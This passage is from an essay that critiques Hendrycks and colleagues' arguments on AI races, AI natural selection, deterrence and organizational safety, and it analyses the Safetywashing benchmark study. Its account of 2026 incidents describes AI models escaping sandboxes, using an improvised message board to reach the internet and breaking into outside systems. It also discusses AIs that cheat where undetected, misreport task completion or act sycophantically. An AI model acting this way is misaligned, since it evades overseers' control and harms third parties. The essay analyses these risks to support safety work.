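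Hendrycks and colleagues cite the history of leading AI companies as evidence that good intentions won't protect against competitive pressure. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money and keep up with richer rivals. Many of its safety-minded employees later left to form Anthropic, which was meant to focus more on safety, but Anthropic then decided that it had to sell products too. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the values of safety-minded employees "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

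Anthropic has since provided a test of this claim. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. A rewritten version took effect on February 24, 2026. According to a Semafor report that month, "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

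This is close to what the 2023 argument predicts. A company founded for the sake of safety withdrew a promise that would be expensive to keep if its rivals didn't make it too. But "do not stand a chance" still seems too strong. Anthropic made the pledge in a competitive market, and the new version leaves room for a pause by a company that is well ahead. Anthropic may also have changed its mind about what a pause by one firm would achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues had written that ethical developers who slowed down would give an advantage to unscrupulous ones. They meant this as a criticism of the race, but any company can use it as a reason not to stop.

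The revised condition also depends on the company's judgment of how far ahead it is. Hendrycks and Woodside had already worried about developers misjudging a rival's position, and that mistake matters more under a rule that allows only a clear leader to pause.

### Selection among AI systems

The third argument in the overview treats AI systems as the competitors. It draws on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) and starts with the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions do not require genes or living things.

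Hendrycks thinks that AI systems meet all three conditions. They differ because developers use different algorithms, data and computing power. They pass on characteristics because developers adapt new models from old ones and imitate their rivals' successful models. Some spread faster than others because companies will choose more accurate or cheaper systems, and systems that are good at preserving themselves may be harder to remove. Recommendation algorithms already work somewhat like this. The formats that keep people watching survive, and platforms that refuse to use addictive formats lose their audience to platforms that use them.

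Hendrycks and colleagues next argue that natural selection often favors selfishness, pointing to lions that kill cubs and ants that enslave other ants. For AI, they compare a system that follows the rule "never break the law" with one that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second system has more options, so it may do better when cheating is advantageous and hard to detect. If competition is intense enough, they expect selfish systems to become the most common. To illustrate where this might lead, they imagine a new species of humans that doesn't age, copies itself easily and gets 30 percent faster at thinking every year. After ten years, its members would think roughly 14 times as fast as at the start.

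The argument depends heavily on the word "selfish", which Hendrycks and colleagues apply to any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense, whether or not the systems have bad intentions. A system that automates a task and leaves many people jobless is selfish in this sense, even if it has no idea what a person is. The definition is broad enough that power looms would seem to qualify as well. Selection for this kind of selfishness is very likely, because businesses want to automate work. It doesn't follow that the same process will produce systems that lie to their owners or resist being shut down, which are the behaviors that make the end of the story frightening. Hendrycks and colleagues try to connect the two with the law-breaking example, but it works only when the people in charge can't detect the cheating.

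The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied directly to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they argue that processes can be more or less Darwinian, an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose work Hendrycks had also used to state Lewontin's conditions more exactly. They argue that the more intelligent agents direct an evolutionary process from above, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. They compare AI to domesticated animals, since developers can choose which systems to continue and may well want docility and obedience. In a talk called *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, Boudry gives the example of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. He thinks that AI systems are unlikely to become selfish even in a highly competitive race.

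In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry finds it strange that people neglect the evolutionary argument in favor of the more popular one, that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He writes that Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things. But he objects that, with AI, humans are doing the selecting.

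Hendrycks and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that people have only "nominal influence" over which systems spread because companies must choose the most competitive ones. This answer overlooks what customers want. An assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product, so competition should discourage disobedience that customers notice. It should do much less to discourage behavior they don't notice, such as a model misreporting whether it finished a task. Military customers might also want some traits that dog breeders avoid.

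The comparison with dogs also assumes that people continue to do the selecting. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI systems to take over some of the work of designing and choosing their successors, so the standards would no longer be entirely human. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. The domestication argument is therefore persuasive while people can see what they are selecting and still make the choice, and it weakens as either condition fails. Technical research on detecting deception matters to the structural argument because it helps people see what they are selecting.

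### Whether there is a race

Other critics think that talk of a race is itself part of the danger. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), five years before the overview. They distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of describing AI development as one. Both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They asked how researchers should respond and looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation.

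Since then, talk of an AI race has become common in American politics. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the idea. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The article also cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

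The evidence for such a Chinese program is weak. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. A newer five-year plan cautiously mentions exploring paths to general AI. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort would need. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but they have much less money. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues also find that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

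Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the story of a race toward decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and the article's author co-wrote the research paper behind the article, so the two aren't independent. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had funded several of the institutions that promoted the race with China, as well as the Center for AI Safety.

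If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the military part of the 2023 argument needs a correction but isn't refuted. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about nations that *feel* they must build AI quickly. In the calculation above, a leader's decision likewise depends on what the leader believes a rival will do, so a false belief has the same effect as a true one until somebody corrects it. If the other side reacts, an imagined race can become a real one. But the first remedy for a mistaken belief is better information about China, whereas a real race requires a treaty with verification.

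This criticism does little to weaken the corporate argument. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race between the United States and China largely a Western story. It adds that the actual race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States, which the same government could regulate.

An essay on Lawfare objects to the race metaphor because military AI is a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no finish line, and because others copy AI knowledge too quickly for a leader to keep it to itself. This is a good reason to doubt the 99 percent figure in the overview's example, which assumes that holding back once means losing later. The objection matters less for the flash war or hurried product launches, which require only that rivals keep trying to stay ahead.

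Hendrycks and colleagues used the word "race" as a warning, and wrote that AI systems would win it rather than any country or company. But they named a risk category "AI race", a phrase lobbyists were using to argue against safety rules, and didn't discuss the risk of spreading it.

### From public control to deterrence

The overview proposes six remedies for the race:

- **Safety regulation.** Governments would hold all developers to a common standard, with independent regulators who act before a disaster happens.
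- **Data documentation.** Companies would have to report and justify the data they use to train models.
- **Human oversight.** People would keep making the important decisions, above all any decision to launch nuclear weapons.
- **AI for cyberdefense.** Better defenses would make cyberattacks less likely to succeed.
- **International coordination.** States would agree on standards or treaties, ideally with verification and enforcement.
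- **Public control of general-purpose AI.** Nations might eventually develop advanced AI together in one project, as they study particle physics together at CERN.

Regulation best addresses the corporate race, because a rule that applies to every company removes the advantage of breaking it, at least within one country. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rules should favor companies with better safety rather than those with better lawyers, but don't explain how to write such rules. Data documentation may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it seems to have little effect on a race. Human oversight would need international coordination to last, since the officers in their story also believed in keeping a human in the loop and gave it up under competitive pressure.

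Public control would do the most to ease the race, because a single shared project would have no rivals. It would also concentrate enormous power, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn elsewhere in the overview that AI could help a regime entrench itself permanently. The effect on the race also depends on who joins, since a national project, or a joint one without China, would look to outsiders like another competitor. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that public control "may eventually be necessary".

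Two years later Hendrycks published a strategy that relied much less on trust, written with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, a company with military contracts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for instance by cyberattack, so if a state seems to be building AI that would threaten everyone else, its rivals can threaten to disable the project. Because each state knows this, each has a reason not to try building such AI.

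Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable, and they deny that they are calling for attacks. They contrast this deterrence with calls for one country to seize a monopoly on superintelligence. Wang's co-authorship is a little surprising, since Transformer reports that he took out a full-page newspaper ad just after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration saying that America must win the "AI War".

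MAIM reduces the danger of holding back in the 10-against-99 comparison. If sabotage stopped a rival's project nine times out of ten, the chance of losing a war by holding back would fall from 99 percent to about 10 percent, roughly the same as the chance of extinction from arming. With the other simple assumptions unchanged, a leader would then arm only if defeat seemed about as bad as extinction. These figures are again invented, and they leave out the chance that sabotage itself starts a war.

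That chance is one of the main objections in Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They consider deterrence a promising strategy, partly because, unlike a race, it would slow both sides down. But they warn that it risks military escalation, and they think it would probably delay progress rather than stop it permanently. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

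In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues themselves quoted Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, as saying that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". This objection applies only partly to MAIM, which is meant to deter dangerous projects before they can have accidents. It doesn't address accidents in projects that rivals haven't noticed or don't consider threatening.

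The overview's chapter on rogue AI had also proposed a shared off-switch with which countries including the United States, Britain and China could shut down AI systems worldwide in an emergency. Under MAIM, each state would in effect be able to shut down the other's projects without an agreement. This requires less trust than a treaty, but it works only if those projects stay vulnerable. Better cyberdefense, one of the six remedies proposed in 2023, would gradually remove that vulnerability.

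## Organizational failure as a source of catastrophic risk

Accidents would still happen even if an agreement ended every AI race. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (Hendrycks et al., 2023) gives accidents their own chapter, which opens with the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded about 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing everyone on board. NASA had some of the best engineers in the world, and nobody there wanted the launch to go wrong.

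Hendrycks and colleagues argue that complex technologies produce accidents nobody can foresee, but that some organizations run such technologies for long periods without a catastrophe. They attribute this to the organizations' culture, procedures and structure, all of which managers can change.

### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

The claim about complexity comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways designers can't fully plan for and are so tightly coupled that a failure in one part spreads before operators can work out what is happening. He called these accidents normal because the structure of the system produces them, even if they are rare.

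At Three Mile Island, a yellow maintenance tag covered lights that would have shown the operators that a valve in the emergency water supply was closed. Hanging a tag on a control panel is sensible, and a safety review probably wouldn't have flagged it. But a presidential commission later concluded that the eight minutes without this water added to the operators' confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The worse problem was a relief valve that had stuck open while a light on the panel made it appear closed. The tag is therefore a good example of how small things can hide a fault, but it does little to explain the meltdown.

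Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is harder to manage than nuclear power. Reactors rest on well-understood theory, while nobody fully understands how a deep learning system works, and new abilities can appear during training without warning. Flaws can also stay hidden for a long time. KataGo played Go far better than any human, but researchers later found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

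The Center for AI Safety's example of an AI accident that has already happened is much simpler than Perrow's. OpenAI researchers were training a system to write uplifting text when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. The system produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it. A single mistake caused this, and a routine check could have caught it.

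Perrow concluded from his theory that better management could make many dangerous technologies tolerable, but that societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because their accidents were unavoidable and potentially catastrophic. The same reasoning could support not building advanced AI at all. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend that organizations expect accidents and keep them from growing into catastrophes.

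This hope comes from research on high reliability organizations, which run a hazardous system for long periods with very few catastrophes. A group at Berkeley that included the political scientist Todd La Porte studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among other cases. People in such organizations are preoccupied with failure. They report mistakes and anomalies, study near misses, look for dangers that haven't appeared yet and practice responding to surprises.

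The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this optimism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared the two schools using the American nuclear arsenal, whose record of no accidental nuclear detonations seemed to support the high reliability researchers. He found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

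Sagan thought organizations learn less from close calls than the high reliability school suggested. People who expect blame for a near miss have a reason to hide it, and secrecy keeps one unit from learning what happened in another. Safety devices can also cause accidents, as the alarm nearly did. La Porte objected to the way Sagan had presented his group's views in a 1994 reply called "A Strawman Speaks Up".

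This dispute is hard to settle with evidence because an organization with a clean record may be reliable or lucky, and a near miss may show that the defenses are weak or that they worked. Hendrycks and colleagues cite both Perrow and La Porte but don't mention the disagreement. They warn that high reliability practices are "not a panacea" and that AI developers will need to go beyond them. One reason is that a carrier crew lands similar aircraft thousands of times, while an AI company may replace its most dangerous system several times a year.

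### Safety culture and layers of defense

Hendrycks and colleagues call safety culture, the degree to which members of an organization treat safety as a goal of their own work rather than an outside constraint, one of the most important human factors. In a strong safety culture, leaders commit to safety, everyone takes personal responsibility for it, and people can raise problems without fear of punishment. They also recommend a questioning attitude, which means continually looking for discrepancies that could lead to errors, and a security mindset, which means asking how an attacker would make the system fail.

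Some examples in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* are weaker than they look. The paper reports a claim by Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. The article it cites is headlined "Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never '00000000'", but the paper doesn't mention the denial. It also uses the Manhattan Project as an example of researchers accepting some chance of extinction, because one scientist had calculated that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. But the team kept checking and debating the calculation until the day of the test, which is what a questioning attitude requires.

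Culture is also one layer in the Swiss cheese model of safety, associated with the psychologist James Reason. Every defense has holes, so an organization stacks several different ones and relies on the holes not lining up. Hendrycks and colleagues name five possible layers for AI: safety culture, red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency.

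Layers help enormously if they fail separately. Suppose that each of five layers misses 10 percent of hazards. This figure and the ones that follow are invented for illustration and don't come from the overview. If the misses are independent, the share of hazards that gets through all five layers is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that in 1 percent of cases a common cause disables all five layers at once. The share becomes

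0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01001,

which is about 1 in 100, a thousand times worse.

| Defenses | Share of hazards that gets through |
| --- | --- |
| Five independent layers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five layers, with a common cause in 1 percent of cases | About 1 in 100 |
| Six layers, with the same common cause | About 1 in 100 |
| Five layers, with a common cause in 0.5 percent of cases | About 1 in 200 |

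The sixth layer reduces the total by less than a tenth of 1 percent, so a company in this position should look for weaknesses its existing layers share instead of adding more. Poor safety culture is a likely one, even though Hendrycks and colleagues list safety culture as a layer. A company that treats safety as box-ticking will probably hire its red team too late, ignore its anomaly detector and underspend on security. In a 2004 paper about guards at nuclear sites, Sagan argued that extra guards can make each guard less careful, because each expects the others to be watching, and that managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

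### Safety relative to capabilities

An organization can care about safety and still spend its effort on work that doesn't reduce risk. Hendrycks and colleagues write that most AI researchers don't understand how to reduce overall risk from AI, because greater intelligence makes a system safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Their example is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model to suit users' preferences. This makes the model less likely to produce toxic language, a common measure of safety. But users also prefer smarter assistants, so the same training improves its planning and coding. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that research reduces overall risk only if it improves safety relative to general capabilities, and a company can't know this unless it measures both.

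Safetywashing means presenting capability gains or token measures as progress on safety. A company might advertise better reasoning as closer adherence to human values, or publicize its dedication to safety while employing very few people to work on it. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this as an organizational failure, but outsiders can detect it only with good measures of safety.

A year later Hendrycks and a team drawn largely from CAIS checked whether the usual measures were good enough. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare models. They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and arranged the scores in a matrix *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found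 the first principal component, PC₁, which is the direction along which the models differ most, and gave each model a single score for its position along that direction:

Capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This score captured 70.8 percent of the variance in the chat models' results. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. They made a similar comparison with the computing power used to train 21 of the models.

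For comparison, they note that math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5 percent. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. They treated correlations below 40 percent as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
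| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the facts don't settle the answer | −37.3% |
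| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that developers could raise their scores on many safety benchmarks simply by training bigger models. These included ETHICS, a benchmark whose creation Hendrycks had led. ETHICS measures whether a model knows what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. Scaling up won't solve a problem like that, so it is a better target for safety research.

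The choice of formula also affects how closely a calibration score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. For chat models, root mean square calibration error had a 20.1 percent correlation with accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation because it also includes a term that improves as a model becomes more accurate. Ren and colleagues also found that warnings from a benchmark's creators didn't prevent misuse. BBQ's creators included a second set of questions, whose answers are clear from the text, only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure.

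The study doesn't show that all work connected with a highly correlated benchmark is safetywashing. Researchers use GPQA, for example, in experiments on whether people can supervise systems that know more than they do. These experiments measure how well the supervision works, but the correlation in the table comes from the models' own test scores. Ren and colleagues answer that existing evaluations of supervision don't separate safety from general ability. That may be true, but it is a separate criticism. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

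Later research makes safety look even harder to measure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether a recorded series of agent actions was unsafe. Models' R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when success on safe and unsafe records was averaged. The correlation was only 0.16 when the score covered only how often a model correctly called safe records safe.

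R-Judge's official score, called F1, also rewards a model that always answers "unsafe". Such a model finds every unsafe record, and since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, 52.7 percent of its answers are right. This gives

F1 = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69.

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

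Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those that did well on one of two benchmarks seemed to do badly on the other (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored as the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it labeled almost every harmless record in R-Judge unsafe. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model may look safe partly because it isn't competent enough to finish.

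*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared tests with the same label across 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same capability ranked models similarly, but tests of refusal, safety detection or bias often had correlations near or below zero with others with the same label. Low correlations don't make these tests bad, since one label may cover several properties. But Hendrycks and colleagues asked companies to measure safety relative to capabilities, and a company that can choose among safety tests with conflicting results can probably find one that makes its progress look good.

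### What the overview asks companies to do

Hendrycks and colleagues make ten recommendations to AI companies:

- Hire external red teams to look for hazards before deciding whether to release a system.
- Present positive evidence that a plan for training or release is safe before going ahead, rather than waiting for someone else to show that it is dangerous.
- Release systems in stages, and hold back more powerful ones until current ones have proved safe over time.
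- Review research for dangerous uses before publishing it, and don't open-source the most powerful systems.
- Prepare response plans for security and safety incidents.
- Appoint a chief risk officer, and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board.
- Have the chief risk officer review major decisions about training and deployment, and make clear who is ultimately responsible for them.
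- Follow safe design principles, such as redundancy, loose coupling and separation of duties.
- Protect models and research secrets against thieves, eventually including hostile governments.
- Put at least 30 percent of research scientists on safety.

Loose coupling follows directly from Perrow, since a failure that spreads slowly gives people time to notice it. The 30 percent figure has less support. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers publish fifty papers on general capabilities for every one on safety, but they offer 30 percent as a suggestion without deriving it. A headcount quota would also tempt companies to relabel capabilities researchers as safety researchers, which is a form of safetywashing.

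A short story in the chapter shows how little a chief risk officer can do alone. A company hires one only because regulators require it. She warns that its next model could help hackers, but the other executives outvote her, and the model does help one. When she asks to delay the following model, the chief executive says that things turned out fine last time. She resigns, and a non-disparagement agreement prevents her from explaining why. Terrorists later use the newest model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. An audit team that reported to the board might have taken her warning past the executives, although the board would still have had to act on it.

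### Whether organizations can fail without competition

One executive in this story defends the company by saying its competitors have done much less. Competition thus helps cause the failure, although the story is meant to illustrate weak organization.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that catastrophes happen even when competitive pressure is low. Their main examples are Challenger, Chernobyl and an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union. They write that the space race had faded by 1986, when Challenger was lost, and that the Soviet state ran the Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk facilities.

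Their account of Challenger relies on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) partly undermines this claim. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and they gradually came to regard the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. But she thought that scarce money and competition had helped create production pressure, which had become part of the culture in which people judged what was safe.

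NASA had promised Congress a shuttle that would fly often and cheaply, and planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves blame a culture of keeping up the pace of launches. They are right that NASA wasn't racing the Soviet Union to a goal, but it was under pressure to compete with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellite launches.

Sverdlovsk is a weaker example. In April 1979 a military facility there released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons but was secretly making them for a possible war with the West. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the program who later defected, gave a secondhand account of the accident in *Biohazard* (1999). He wrote that the plant worked around the clock in three shifts, and that workers removed a clogged filter but nobody recorded it in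 the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without one. Hendrycks and colleagues include military competition between states in their definition of the AI race, and by that definition Sverdlovsk was a product of an arms race.

Chernobyl better supports the claim that organizational failure can cause a catastrophe without competitive pressure. No rival was about to build a better reactor, and the explosion happened during a badly run safety test. Pressure to produce electricity played some part, because a grid controller asked the plant to keep supplying power, which delayed the test until an unprepared night shift was on duty. But any power company has to meet demand, whether or not it has competitors.

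The cases show that organizations can fail without a race, but not that they fail without outside pressure. Pressure alone also doesn't explain which organization fails, or how. For example, the Cold War didn't require a shift at Sverdlovsk to leave a missing filter out of the logbook.

In a later chapter on how the risks interact, Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. In one of their scenarios, an intense race and weak organizational safety lead a research team to mistake general capabilities work for safety work. Models then improve faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control them and intensifies the race. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that society should use broad measures that address several sources of risk at once. This is a reasonable response to the overlap, but it doesn't explain how to tell the sources apart in a particular accident. Comparing organizations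 that face the same race would help, since the race couldn't explain any difference between their records.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely, and both disclosed serious accidents in July 2026. Both accidents happened during tests of how well AI models could attack computers.

OpenAI's models escaped from sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed in late May that a model was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. They closed one security hole, rebuilt the software service that the models had overloaded,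 and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the models were back on the internet.

The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on July 19. OpenAI connected the alert to the break-in the next day and announced its involvement on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

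Parts of this accident fit Perrow's theory. The models chained together previously unknown flaws in a service normally used to install software packages. But the accident wasn't entirely unforeseeable, because people inside OpenAI had seen early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A high reliability organization would have passed an anomaly like the one in May to whoever was responsible for security.

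The layers of defense also had a common cause of failure. OpenAI's public products run with instructions and automatic checks that limit misbehavior, and the company already monitored its models' written reasoning during much of their training. It applied none of these protections to the tests that led to the break-in, because the tests were internal evaluations. This left the sandbox as the main safeguard. OpenAI later found that its public product's instructions and surrounding software could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since the company refined its monitors using lessons from the incident.

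Anthropic's failure was simpler. It had given models with reduced safeguards to an outside organization for testing, and a mistake in the test setup left internet access open. In three incidents, models that had been told they had no internet access broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment. The company usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

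The earliest incident took place in April, and Anthropic didn't find it for about three months. It began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Rep. Casar's office published a letter to the company pointing this out and complaining that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. High reliability researchers would approve of how quickly Anthropic learned from a competitor's accident, but it took that accident to prompt the search. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe.

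Anthropic disclosed another gap in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that block help with biological weapons hadn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

These companies caused harm while trying to measure danger. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned about this in 2023, comparing some AI research to experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. They thought such research might be prudent only with strict safety procedures. Red teaming, the first item on their list of recommendations, is also hazardous if the people who run it don't contain it properly.

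Both companies paused some of their work and changed their procedures. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. On August 26 its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also set clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a run. For the most severe automatic alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Hendrycks and colleagues wanted.

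Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and stopped riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, state clearly what the model may access, and monitor it in real time. Most of these changes address the missing layers.

There is less independent evidence about the organizations than about the models. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety research groups, investigated and published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited them to events from July 7 to July 13. This excluded the warning in May, the response on July 5, and the detection of the breach on July 19, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the organizational failures.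 Anthropic announced on August 31 that it was planning an independent review with METR.

Neither account attributes the problems to competition, but they contain signs of haste. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks that models practice on, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged some as faulty, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. A company with no rivals might have worked more slowly, but it could still have let too many warnings pile up.

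Anthropic now distinguishes two kinds of pacing, much as the overview distinguishes organizational risks from the AI race. Within a company, pacing means choosing safety over speed when they conflict. Across the industry, it means having processes to prevent a race to the bottom, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. Anthropic had already done a good deal of the first kind. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. But Anthropic overlooked tests run by outside organizations, and the first of the three break-ins happened in one of those tests that same month.

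## How the categories were taught, funded and cited

Hendrycks and his co-authors had warned about weak safety cultures and thin defenses years before the accidents of 2026. The warnings could help a laboratory only if its staff knew about them. Researchers could have encountered these ideas in blog posts, a course, a conference workshop, prize competitions or a textbook, and what they learned about causes outside the model depended a good deal on which source they used.

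### Previews and audiences

Many machine-learning researchers probably first heard of the 2021 paper from a short preview, the October blog post *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021). It explained three of the paper's four areas, with two example problems for each and a picture for most of them. One picture showed a boat in a video game that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Hendrycks wrote that the full paper described several more problems, but he didn't name the fourth area, External Safety. A version for an online forum of alignment researchers added a sentence that mentioned it without explaining it.

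The preview had to leave something out, and systemic safety problems, such as a poorly informed government, are harder to illustrate than a burning boat. But systemic safety was the only area about a model's surroundings, so anyone who read only the preview would have thought the paper was just a list of problems inside models.

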